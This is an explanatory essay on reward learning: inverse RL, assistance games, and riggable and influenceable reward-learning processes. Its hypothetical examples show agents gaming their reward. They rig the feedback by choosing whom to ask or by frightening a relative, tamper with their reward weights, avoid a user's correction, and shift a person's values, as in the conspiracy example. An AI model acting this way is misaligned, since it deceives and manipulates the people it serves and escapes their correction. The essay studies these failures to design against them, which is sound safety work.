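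Suppose the patient picks her own treatment, and the better one is worth 10 more to her. With β = 0.139, she picks it four times out of five, as often as the relative was right. If the treatments differed by only 5, she would pick the better one two times out of three with the same β. In the Boltzmann model, people are thus more reliable when more is at stake, which answers part of the complaint about fixed error rates.

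Demonstrations cost the demonstrator time, so an agent should choose which ones to request. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the starting state for each demonstration by expected information gain, the average amount by which the observation will reduce uncertainty. An equivalent formula is

I(o ; θ) = H(o) − Σ_θ b(θ) H(o | θ)

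where H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term says how unpredictable the observation is now, and the second says how unpredictable it would remain if the agent knew θ. For the relative who is right 80% of the time, the gain is 0.99 − 0.72 = 0.27 bits.

Leaving out the second term can make a method fail completely. An earlier method, by Kweon and colleagues, requests demonstrations that pass through states where the expert's action is hard to predict. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on a grid with a "jail", a square that no one can leave. All actions there are equally good under every reward hypothesis, so a Boltzmann expert always chooses at random. This makes the entropy as high as possible, but the expert's choice reveals nothing about the reward, so the information gain is zero. The earlier method kept querying the jail indefinitely and learned nothing useful. Bajgar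 and colleagues' two methods found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs.

Reward-EIG measures information about the reward function, while PAC-EIG measures only information about whether the agent's current choice in each state is right, nearly right or wrong. If one action is worth either 5 or 7 and the alternative is worth 1, Reward-EIG may use a demonstration to find out whether the first action is worth 5 or 7, although it is the better choice either way. On a 10 × 10 grid with two possible starting points, a version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to the states the agent will visit reached zero loss by the fiftieth query and clearly outperformed the alternatives. On a smaller grid where the agent could start anywhere, Reward-EIG, PAC-EIG and an older method based on the risk of large losses all performed about equally well.

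A policy is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its expected return is within ε of the best possible. Bajgar and colleagues prove that PAC-EIG eventually finds such a policy. Until it does, there must be a state where the agent's choice has a real chance of being badly wrong, and watching the expert in that state yields at least a minimum amount of information. The initial uncertainty is finite, so the agent needs only finitely many demonstrations. The resulting bound on their number is very loose. For 100 states, four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it is about 1.5 trillion. The proof also assumes that the agent knows β.

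Accepting or rejecting a suggestion is a choice too, but it may reveal something other than a preference. A programmer may reject a sweeping rewrite of some code because it is worse, or because checking it would take all afternoon. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, put both reasons into the observation model:

P(accept) = σ(κ [ΔV − ρ g(d)]), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

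ΔV is how much better the proposal is for the user, d is how far it departs from the present version, g(d) turns that distance into effort, ρ is how much the user minds the effort, and κ is how decisively she responds.

Zhu and colleagues prove, under mild conditions on how value and effort grow with distance, that the proposal that tells the assistant most about ρ is always one the user will probably reject. In their illustration, ΔV = d, g(d) = d², κ = 1 and ρ = 0.5. At d = 2, the user is equally likely to accept or reject, and the Fisher information about ρ, which measures how sensitive her response is to ρ, is 4. At d = 3, she accepts only 18% of the time, and the Fisher information is about 12. Very small and very large changes reveal little about ρ, because she can easily check the small ones whatever her ρ is and will refuse the large ones anyway.

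Zhu and colleagues tested a planner that looks two proposals ahead and updates its belief after each imagined response. In a task where the best proposals were hard to check, it led simulated users to their goal in 51.5% of runs, against 21.5% for a planner that looked one step ahead. In a second task, it succeeded in 81.5% of runs, against 55.5% for a planner that also looked two steps ahead but kept its belief fixed, much like the mean MDP. The advantage disappeared when proposals were easy to check. The simulated users followed the same response model that the planner assumed, so the experiments don't show how well that model describes real programmers.

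### When the person knows the agent is learning

In an assistance game, unlike in the settings so far, the demonstrator takes the learner into account. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced these games in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A human and a robot share a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on both their actions. Both know the prior over θ, but only the human knows θ itself. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies a version in which the human moves first at each step, and the robot sees her move, updates its belief and then acts. Her policy π_H(a_H | s, b; θ) can depend on the robot's belief b, because that belief affects what the robot will do next.

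The robot's new belief after seeing a_H is

b⁺(θ) = b(θ) π_H(a_H | s, b; θ) / Σ_θ' b(θ') π_H(a_H | s, b; θ')

The denominator contains the probability of her action under goals she doesn't have, so the belief transition depends on her whole policy, including how she would act under those goals. Suppose a patient who wants to practise walking always reaches for her walking frame, and a patient who wants pain relief reaches for it half the time, because she keeps her pills in its basket. Reaching for the frame then doubles the odds that she wants to walk. If patients who want pain relief start ringing a bell instead, reaching for the frame becomes almost conclusive evidence of wanting to walk, even though patients who want to walk behave as before.

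Lazarski and Fernández Fisac work through an example with building blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human and the robot will add one each. There are two possible target shapes, called "wide" and "tall" here. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong block loses 1.

Suppose the robot assumes that the human acts as if she were building alone, and that she is as rational as possible. If she wants the wide shape, she must put her block at the side. If she wants the tall one, she can start with either block, so she starts at the side half the time. When the robot has belief b in "wide" and sees a block go to the side, its new belief is

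b⁺ = b × 1 / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b / (1 + b)

A starting belief of 0.25 rises only to 0.4. Modeling the human as more rational doesn't help, because she already chooses perfectly and the tall shape leaves her indifferent.

The robot will add a second block at the side only if its belief in "wide" reaches one half, and 2b/(1 + b) ≥ ½ only when b ≥ 1/3. When b is below 1/3, a human who wants the wide shape cannot correct the robot in one step. Whether she puts her block at the side or on top, the robot puts the next one in the other place and completes the tall shape. A second piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the belief from 0.4 to 0.57, but by then the building is finished.

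To remove this bound, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot assume that the human acts to inform. In their model she imagines working with the naive robot just described, supposes that it sometimes makes mistakes according to the Boltzmann formula, and picks her block with its response in mind. With b = 0.25 and β = 1 for the imagined robot, her expected rewards are:

| She wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
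|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Tall | 1.20 | 1.76 |

If she wants the tall shape, she is no longer indifferent. She puts her block on top because that would leave the naive robot certain of her goal and less likely to make a mistake. A fully rational human would therefore put a block at the side only if she wanted the wide shape. A robot that reasons this way becomes certain of "wide" as soon as it sees a block at the side, whatever nonzero probability it first gave that goal. This inference depends on the imagined mistakes. If the naive robot never erred, both moves would be worth the same under each goal whenever b is below 1/3, and a robot could learn nothing from her choice.

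The proof covers what Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call action-separable games. In these games, the human's best informative actions for different goals never overlap, and choosing one of them doesn't reduce the team's reward. After a single action, the team can do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. No strategy can do better, so the result is optimal for the whole game. The theorem doesn't cover games in which one action is best for several goals.

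The robot's certainty also depends on the human reasoning as the model says. We can count how often each robot builds the wrong shape when b = 0.25 is the true frequency of "wide":

| Robot assumes | Human ignores the robot | Human acts to inform |
|---|---|---|
| She ignores the robot | 25% | 25% |
| She acts to inform | 37.5% | 0% |

The 37.5% comes from people who want the tall shape but happen to start at the side, which the robot mistakes for a signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge earlier doubts of this kind, but answer that a robot that interprets actions as signals is more responsive, and so gives the human more control over the result even when its model of her is inaccurate. This is a good reason to prefer such a robot if people can learn how it interprets their actions. In this example, the naive robot does better for someone who meets the robot only once and doesn't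 know the convention.

### Behaviour that fits several rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, argue that the robot can't discover both how people choose and what they want just by watching them, however long it watches. They explain behaviour by pairing a reward function with a planner, which is a rule that turns reward functions into choices. A perfectly rational planner with reward R behaves exactly like a perfectly anti-rational planner with reward −R. A planner that ignores rewards and repeats the observed behaviour fits just as well. Preferring the simplest pair doesn't solve the problem, because some of the absurd pairs are about as simple as any that fit.

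The carer would face the same difficulty if the relative might be spiteful. Suppose the relative is equally likely to be right 80% of the time or only 20% of the time, whichever treatment the patient prefers. The answer "A" has probability ½ under both hypotheses, so the carer's belief stays at 0.6, even after ten answers of "A" in a row. Those ten answers would show that either the patient prefers A and the relative is honest, or the patient prefers B and the relative is spiteful. To learn which treatment the patient prefers, the carer needs an assumption that the answers don't supply, such as that relatives usually mean well.

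Some ambiguity remains even if the modeller has the right planner. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which reward functions different kinds of data can't tell apart. One way to change a reward function without changing behaviour is to pick any number Φ(s) for each state and set

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γ Φ(s') − Φ(s)

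Along any path, each added Φ cancels with the one subtracted at the next step, leaving only −Φ(s) from the start. So Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) for every action. The same factor then appears in the numerator and denominator of the Boltzmann formula, so the choice probabilities don't change. Even unlimited demonstrations could not distinguish R from R'. This doesn't matter for an agent that only has to choose well, because R and R' have the same optimal policies.

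Other ambiguities can do harm when circumstances change. Suppose an exercise ends half the time in a steady walk and half the time in a fall. A patient who values the walk at 10 and the fall at 0 will make the same choices as one who values each at 5, because the exercise is worth 5 on average to both. If a handrail then raises the chance of a steady walk to nine in ten, the exercise becomes worth 9 to the first patient but stays at 5 for the second. The carer could not have learned which patient was which from any record of their choices before the handrail was installed.

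### Rewards out of sight

In the usual reinforcement-learning set-up, the agent sees its reward at every step. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen et al., 2024) adds a second process, the monitor, which determines when the agent sees its reward. The monitor has its own states and actions, and using it may bring a negative reward. The environment still produces a reward at every step, but the agent may get only a symbol that means "no reading". The agent must still maximise the total reward, including the rewards it never sees.

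In a meta-MDP, the monitor's state becomes part of the state s, and the observation model depends on it. If a pain nurse visits only on Mondays, a carer may be better off starting a new drug on Sunday. The carer must not treat "no reading" as a reward of zero, since a drug that hurts from Tuesday to Sunday would then look harmless. If the monitor never reveals the reward for some action, the carer may never learn whether that action is best.

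Kosoy (2019) examines that extreme in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*. One of two actions leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which and always observes the same thing. If both possibilities are equally likely, it can expect ½ per step whatever it does. An agent that knew the answer would earn 1 per step after the first. At γ = 0.9, the expected discounted totals are 5 and 9.5, and experience can't close the gap. Replacing the hidden reward with its average, as in the case of the destroyed coin, gives the right expected value for every policy. But the gap doesn't appear in the averaged problem, where the best policy also earns only 5.

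Kosoy's solution is to allow only reward functions that give the same reward to states that no sequence of actions and observations could tell apart. An agent can still care about things it doesn't normally see. For example, a woman in Dominica can value a life saved by her donation in Africa, since someone could check whether the person survived. Kosoy proves that for every reward function of this kind, some experiment is certain to end and gives an estimate of the reward that is right on average. Running the experiment may require giving up reward. In one of Kosoy's illustrations, a machine makes paperclips inside a closed box, and opening the shutter to look at them ruins them.

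The restriction excludes some things people care about. A carer may want to spare an unresponsive patient pain, even if no test could show whether the patient feels any. Kosoy's definition requires the reward to be the same whether or not the patient is in pain, so an agent built on it would have no reason to give the patient a painkiller just in case.

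## What goes wrong when actions can steer what is learned?

Observation models are hard to specify. Instead of estimating how often each relative is right, a designer may tell the carer to ask one relative and treat the answer as final. Suppose the carer already knows that the patient's daughter will say "mobility" and the patient's son will say "pain relief". The carer can then choose which reward function to learn by choosing whom to ask. If mobility is easier to provide, a carer who wants a high score will ask the daughter.

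*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses this problem for agents that learn a reward function while trying to maximise it. Human feedback helps determine such an agent's score, so the agent has a reason to influence the feedback.

### Rules that turn histories into rewards

A history, h, is the full record of an agent's actions and observations. A reward-learning process is a rule P(R | h) that assigns a probability to each reward function R once the history is complete. Armstrong (2017), in *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning*, proposed this as a universal definition, since interviews, demonstrations and cooperative games all end with probabilities of this kind. Each R gives a number to a whole history, and averaging over them gives an expected reward function:

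e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h) R

The agent's score comes from whatever it has learned by the end, so the value of a policy π is

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R(h)

where P(h | π) averages over the agent's prior about its environment. The history matters twice here, because R scores what happened and because h determines how likely each R is. An agent can therefore raise V either by doing better under a given R or by making an easier R more likely.

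The definition doesn't require a prior over reward functions or an observation model, so it covers rules that can hardly be called learning. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a companion essay to the paper, gives the example of a coin tossed and left on a rock. An agent may visit the coin in an hour, and has to estimate the probability that it will show heads in two hours. The agent's estimate starts at ½ and moves to certainty after its last look, as a learner's would, but the agent can also turn the coin over during the visit.

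### A child asks for career advice

The paper's running example is a child who doesn't know whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child can ask one parent, and adopts whichever career that parent names. A banker's reward is easier to earn, so R_B is worth 10 and R_D is worth 1. There are four possible environments, one for each pair of answers the parents could give. In μ_BD, for instance, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor".

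The rule P(R | h) is the same throughout. Whether the child can exploit it depends on what the child believes about its parents:

| Possible environments | Expected reward function if it asks the mother | If it asks the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ_BB or μ_DD, ½ each | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | Uninfluenceable |
| All four, ¼ each | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | Unriggable but influenceable |
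| μ_BD for certain | R_B | R_D | Riggable |

A process is unriggable if, from every point in the history onwards, every policy gives the same expected value of e(h), and riggable otherwise. A child who knows that the parents disagree as in μ_BD can get R_B by asking the mother, so the child is in effect choosing a career.

A small increase in what the agent can do may be enough to make a process riggable. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that earns rewards for admitting people to the secret parts of a forum if they know the password, "Fidelio". Letting the bot ask people for the password does no harm, but if it can say anything, it can tell them the password and then collect the reward for letting them in.

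A process is uninfluenceable if the environment settles the reward function, or at least its probabilities, and the agent only has to work out which environment it is in. Formally, there must be a distribution η(R | μ) such that, for every history,

P(R | h) = Σ_μ η(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where P(μ | h) comes from Bayes' rule. If the parents agree, η gives R_B in μ_BB and R_D in μ_DD. The child can ask either parent and will discover the same fact.

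Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Because the agent's beliefs about its environment form a martingale, averaging e(h) over the possible futures gives

Σ_μ P(μ) Σ_R η(R | μ) R

and π does not appear in this expression.

### When influence cancels out on average

The converse fails when all four environments are equally likely. Suppose a suitable η existed. If the mother says "banker", μ_BB and μ_BD are equally likely, and the child becomes certain of R_B. So η would have to give R_B in μ_BD. If the father says "doctor", μ_BD and μ_DD are equally likely, and the child becomes certain of R_D. So η would also have to give R_D in μ_BD, which is a contradiction. μ_BD contains no fact about the right career for the child to discover, because the answer depends on which parent it asks.

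Replying to Armstrong (2020) in *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, Ryan Carey suggests that an uninfluenceable process is like a treatment that has no effect on anyone, while an unriggable process is like one whose effects average to zero. For example, asking the father instead of the mother changes the answer from banker to doctor in μ_BD and from doctor to banker in μ_DB, so the two effects cancel if both environments are equally likely.

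Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, they construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history. The construction may need a larger set of environments, but this set predicts the same observations as the original. Since V depends on the process only through e(h), the two processes have the same optimal policies.

In the child's case, the four existing environments are enough. Let η give the reward function (3/2)R_B − ½R_D in μ_BB and ½R_B + ½R_D in μ_BD. When the mother says "banker", these two environments are equally likely, and their reward functions average to R_B, as required. The other two environments work the same way with the careers reversed. But (3/2)R_B − ½R_D counts success as a doctor against the child, which neither parent suggested. The equivalence holds algebraically, but it doesn't show that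 the child is learning about anything its parents care about.

*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a follow-up essay from 2021, gives a more natural equivalent example. A ghost has an opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. The child hears "banker" or "doctor" with the same probabilities as before, but the ghost's opinion now determines the answer whichever parent is asked.

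The difference appears if the child finds the mother's diary and learns that she will say "banker". Only μ_BB and μ_BD remain, with equal probability. Asking the mother now leads to R_B for certain, for an expected score of 10, while asking the father still gives each career an even chance, for an expected score of 5.5. This true information has made the process riggable. The ghost's diary would have changed the forecast for both parents equally. The follow-up essay concludes that unriggable but influenceable processes are unstable, because they rely on a coincidence of probabilities that further evidence usually destroys.

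Even while the coincidence lasts, an agent can do a lot of damage. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program whose side depends on a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the program plays white and earns 1 if white wins. If it lands tails, it plays black and earns 1 if white fails to win. Before the toss, the program may swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Each reward function has probability ½ either way, so the process is unriggable, but unriggability doesn't constrain the circumstances in which each reward function comes up. The program will make the swap because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

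*Uninfluenceable learning agents* describes a related problem, in which an agent randomises its own preferences because real learning is slow or incomplete. Suppose the carer thinks the patient is equally likely to want mobility or pain relief, and under the carer's rule, a coin toss settles the question. Tossing the coin leaves the expected reward function unchanged. The carer then gives the treatment that matches the coin and records a reward of 10, although the treatment's true expected value is 5.

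A learning process can look sensible and still be influenceable. In another example from *Learning and manipulating learning*, an AI wants to know whether humans prefer cake or death, and can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. One rule is to pick a guard at random and believe the answer. This is a proper learning process, although what the AI learns may be false. A more careful rule is to ask only after becoming certain which guard is truthful, but the AI can manipulate this process. If it is nearly sure that the red guard is truthful and will say "cake", but finds death easier to deliver, it can avoid becoming certain. If it is powerful enough, it can also force the guard to say "death".

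The property also doesn't guarantee a good reward function. If a designer fixes the reward as "the more the patient smiles, the better", there is nothing left to learn, so the process is uninfluenceable. But the carer would still have a reason to give the patient a drug that makes her smile.

### Giving up reward under every hypothesis

Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions. The possible rewards are:

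| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| R_B | 9 | 10 |
| R_D | 0 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 in each row. But a child who asks the mother adopts R_B and scores 9, while one who asks the father adopts R_D and scores 1. A child who maximises V therefore asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, which means following a policy even though another does better under every reward function the process could select.

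A commenter on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* gives a more alarming version. An agent can give a person heroin or ask first. If it gives the drug, it sees the person's ecstasy and learns that giving heroin is worth 5 and asking 7. If it asks, the person refuses, and the agent learns that giving it is worth −1 and asking 1. The agent therefore gives the heroin and scores 5 instead of 1, although both reward functions favour asking. The commenter finds it strange that the agent knows beforehand how it will update. The martingale property rules this out for a Bayesian learning about a fixed fact.

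Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. Suppose a policy π were sure to earn more reward than the best policy, π*, under every reward function R. For each R, choose a threshold between the lowest reward π can get and the highest reward π* can get. Then π scores above its average threshold, and π* scores below its own. Since the process is unriggable, both policies lead to the same expected reward function. Their average thresholds are therefore equal, because the threshold for a mixture of reward functions is the same mixture of their thresholds. So π would have a higher value than π*, which contradicts the assumption that π* is the best policy.

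A riggable process doesn't always lead to such a sacrifice. Without the penalty, for example, the child loses nothing by asking the mother. But Armstrong and colleagues prove that, for every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions leads to such a sacrifice. The relabelling replaces each reward function with another and preserves mixtures, so the learning rule keeps its structure.

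The construction starts from a point where two actions, a and a′, lead to different expected reward functions, R₁ and R₂. The relabelled versions depend only on which action the agent takes:

| | a | a′ |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelled R₁ | 1 | 2 |
| Relabelled R₂ | −1 | 0 |

Taking a leads to the relabelled R₁ and a score of 1. Taking a′ or any other action leads to the relabelled R₂ and a score of 0. The agent therefore takes a, even though a′ is better by 1 in both rows.

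These reward functions are contrived, so the theorem doesn't establish how often the problem would occur in practice. But it shows that good behaviour with one set of rewards is weak evidence that the learning rule is sound. A designer who needs the agent to learn the rewards can't easily guarantee that they will be harmless.

### Three mistakes in a small grid

Armstrong and colleagues built the career example as a 4 × 3 grid. The father is one square west of the agent's starting point, the mother two squares east, money one square north, and a stethoscope one square south. The money is worth 10 under R_B, and the stethoscope is worth 1 under R_D. Each turn reduces the reward by 0.1 under both reward functions. The agent adopts the answer of the first parent it reaches. If it asks neither, it gives each reward function a probability of ½.

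The agent can be in any of 12 locations, and it can be certain of R_B, certain of R_D or evenly divided between them. This gives 36 combined states, each pairing a physical state with a meta-state. The researchers trained agents with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state by trial and error, and ran it 1,000 times for each setup.

They compared this standard agent with a "counterfactual" agent, which treats the mother's answer as correct whether or not it actually asks her. They also scored both agents by her answer:

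| What the agent believes | Standard agent's policy | Its own estimate | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ_BD for certain | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| μ_DD for certain | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four, ¼ each | Ask the father and do as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| μ_BB or μ_DD, ½ each | Ask the father and do as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

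In the first row, the agent already knows that the mother will say "banker". It still takes four extra turns to go to her and back, because the rule gives R_B a probability of 1 only after she has said so. Going straight to the money would have been better by 0.4 under either reward function.

In the second row, the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor", so it asks neither. Without asking, it values the money at ½ × 10 = 5, or 4.9 after subtracting 0.1 for the one turn. Asking the father and fetching the stethoscope would score only 0.7. The agent's true reward is −0.1, because the money is worthless to someone who should have become a doctor.

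When all four environments are equally likely, the agent asks the father because he is closer. Going to him and then to the right object takes three turns, compared with five by way of the mother. The agent calculates that it will earn 9.7 half the time and 0.7 half the time, or 5.2 on average. But the parents disagree in half the cases, and the agent then fetches the wrong object and earns −0.3. Its true average is therefore ½ × 5.2 − ½ × 0.3 = 2.45.

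Q-learning found good policies for the meta-MDPs as defined, but their meta-level transitions were wrong. In the second row, asking moves the agent from an evenly split belief to certainty of R_D with probability 1. Under Bayes' rule, the agent would have been certain of R_D from the start, because it already knew both answers.

The comparison favours the counterfactual agent because the researchers stipulated that the mother's answer was correct. If they had chosen the father's, the standard agent's 5.2 in the third row would have been its true reward. The standard agent's refusal to ask is stronger evidence against it, since both parents would have given the answer it avoided.

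### What would the parent have said?

The counterfactual agent is an instance of a general repair. Choose a default policy π₀, and define the correct reward function in each environment by what the original process would have learned if the agent had followed π₀:

η(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h)

This η depends only on the environment and the fixed default, so the resulting process is uninfluenceable, whatever the original was like. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose task is to maximise a reward function written in an envelope. If the task refers to what someone wrote there an hour ago, the agent can't affect it. If it refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the note itself. If it refers to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, writing a note is pointless, since the note carries no information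 about that.

The repair works well only if the default policy π₀ collects good evidence without putting pressure on the people who supply it. In the grid, π₀ was to walk east three times, which takes the agent to the mother. If π₀ had led to the money without stopping at either parent, the original process would have stayed evenly divided in every environment. The repaired agent would then treat ½R_B + ½R_D as correct and take the money, even if both parents would have said "doctor". It would repeat the standard agent's mistake and no longer have any reason to correct it.

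The agent also needs a causal model that predicts what would have happened under the default. In the grid, this means knowing how likely each answer is. Outside the grid, someone has to predict what a patient would have said to a carer who behaved differently. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) argues that an agent can learn to estimate this if the mechanisms that produce the feedback are stable and work the same way in the actual and imagined cases. The paper also points out that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction that nobody would have made under the default. Suppose the default is to sit by the bed and listen, and the carer instead starts a painful exercise programme. The agent might then ignore the patient's objection, because under the default there would have been no programme to object to.

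Armstrong and colleagues also describe an algebraic repair that needs a default policy but no counterfactual evidence. After each action, they add a correction to the reward function so that its expected value stays the same as under the default policy. In their example, one action always selects R, while another selects R or R′ with equal probability. If the default is the action that always selects R, the corrected reward is (3/2)R − ½R′ when the other action would have selected R, and ½R + ½R′ when it would have selected R′. These average to R, so the process is unriggable. But when the evidence favours R, the agent now receives less reward for doing well by R′, which is odd because evidence that R is right doesn't imply that doing well by R′ is bad.

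### Tracing the incentive through a diagram

Everitt and colleagues reach similar conclusions using diagrams of what causes an agent's reward. The diagrams contain actions, states, feedback and rewards, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its actions through that thing to a reward. Even when such a path exists, the agent may not have the incentive.

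Their model has an intended reward function, Θ*, and an implemented one, Θ_t, which can change at each step with probability P(Θ_t+1 | Θ_t, Θ*, s, a). This is a meta-level transition whose meta-state is the reward function currently in use, and it covers both the user's corrections and the agent's interference. They define feedback tampering as an agent interfering with the feedback that trains or updates its reward function. Armstrong and colleagues regard riggability as roughly the same as an incentive to tamper with feedback.

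The diagrams help to compare designs that all look reasonable in words. In one test case, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the implemented reward function initially favours rocks. The user will correct it if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the weights on rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. The optimal policies differ as follows:

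| What the agent maximises | What it does |
|---|---|
| Whatever reward it will receive | Sets both weights to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Its present reward function, expecting later changes | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Its present reward function, ignoring later changes | Lets the user correct it and gathers diamonds |
| The intended reward function, using the user's feedback as evidence | Goes to the user at once, if it trusts the user, and then gathers diamonds |
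| What the user would have chosen under a safe default | Predicts the correction and gathers diamonds |

The last two designs are uninfluenceable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense. In both, every path from feedback to reward runs through the agent's own later choices, so the agent can gain from influencing feedback only by making it more informative. This assumes, among other things, that the feedback doesn't directly affect the rest of the world. An agent that seeks more information can still behave badly, for example by forcibly interrogating the user, as Everitt and colleagues mention.

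The Bayesian approach treats feedback as evidence about the intended reward function, which again requires an observation model. Everitt and colleagues point out that the Boltzmann formula doesn't describe feedback that the agent has corrupted.

In the treatment example, the carer begins with a belief of 0.6 in mobility and takes the relative to be right 80% of the time. Suppose the carer can frighten the relative into saying "mobility", whatever the patient wants, and the designer forgot to change the 80% figure for frightened relatives. The belief is then certain to rise to 0.857, and the carer expects 8.57 from the treatment, compared with 8 from an honest question. The true expected reward is still 6. A correct observation model would give the forced answer a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so the belief would stay at 0.6 and the carer would gain nothing from frightening the relative.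 Without that correction, the learning process is riggable even though it uses Bayes' rule at every step.

Designers are likely to discover such omissions late and want to change the learning process while the agent is running. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process humans can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, designers would have to define many details in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

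Everitt and colleagues propose a compromise in which the agent learns by an uninfluenceable process but plans as if that process will never change. The agent then has no reason to stop the user from replacing the process, for instance with one that keeps the present reward function. But because it ignores future changes, it also has no reason to protect the process from accidents.

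## What if values change instead of being discovered?

A process can be uninfluenceable only if there is a fact for the agent to discover, and there may not be one. Suppose the carer initially assigns probability 0.6 to the patient mainly wanting mobility. Six weeks of physiotherapy would lead half of the patients who initially want pain relief to want mobility instead, and would not change what the others want. The carer should then expect that, after physiotherapy, the patient will want mobility with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

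This doesn't break the rule that a Bayesian can't expect to be persuaded, because the first figure is about what the patient wants now and the second is about what she will want in six weeks.

The carer can estimate the patient's changing values with the same update that the office robot uses to estimate its changing position. It is harder to say what the carer should aim for, because deciding whether the patient gets physiotherapy also affects what she will want later. The carer could serve what she wants today or what she will want once she is out of bed, and these may differ.

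### Dynamic-reward MDPs

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this question in terms of a dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a set Θ of reward parameters, a reward function R_θ for each θ in Θ, and one joint transition function

T(s', θ' | s, θ, a)

Here the meta-state θ represents how the person currently evaluates things, rather than a hypothesis about the correct reward. The transition is joint because the person's values and circumstances can affect each other. For example, a patient's values can affect her recovery, and a patient who can walk again may come to value walking more.

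Carroll and colleagues call θ a "cognitive state" because it includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences. They include all three because a program that learns rewards from a person's answers or clicks also picks up her tiredness and mistakes, and nobody has a reliable way to separate these from her values.

They illustrate such a transition with a cooking game in which a robot and a human make onion soup. The human gets a bonus of θ for each onion she delivers and 1 − θ for each plate, on top of the team's score. Doing a task makes her like it more. Each onion moves θ to (1 + θ)/2 and each plate moves it to θ/2, so if she starts at 0, caring only about plates, she is at 0.5 after one onion and 0.75 after two. The robot can change her tastes by blocking her path.

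A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected sum of R_θ over all H steps, including those at which the person would evaluate things differently. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could come to have. An ordinary MDP has only one θ, so it can't be ambiguous in this sense.

Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer already knows Θ and T, so better evidence can't resolve the ambiguity, and the carer would gain nothing by asking another relative.

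### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, an AI system chooses at each step whether to show a man named Bob conspiracy content. If it does, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it leaves him alone, he is his natural self at the next step. His two selves evaluate the system's actions like this:

| | Leave him alone | Show him the content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
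| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob would want the system never to show him the content, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while Influenced Bob would want the system to always show it. No policy is optimal for both, so the DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose that Bob starts as his natural self. One way to score the system is by real-time reward, Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1), where Bob evaluates each step with the values he has at that step. Another is by initial reward, Σ R_θ0(s_t, a_t, s_t+1), where the values he had at the start evaluate every step. If the system always leaves him alone, he remains his natural self and both sums come to 10H. If it always shows him the content, real-time reward counts −100 for the first step and +100 for each later one, while initial reward counts −100 every time:

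| Steps | Leave him alone, either score | Always show, real-time reward | Always show, initial reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | −300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | −1,000 |

With three or more steps, a system that maximises real-time reward turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, while one that maximises initial reward leaves him alone. Both systems make the same predictions about what would happen to Bob and how he would feel at every step, and differ only in which of his evaluations they add up.

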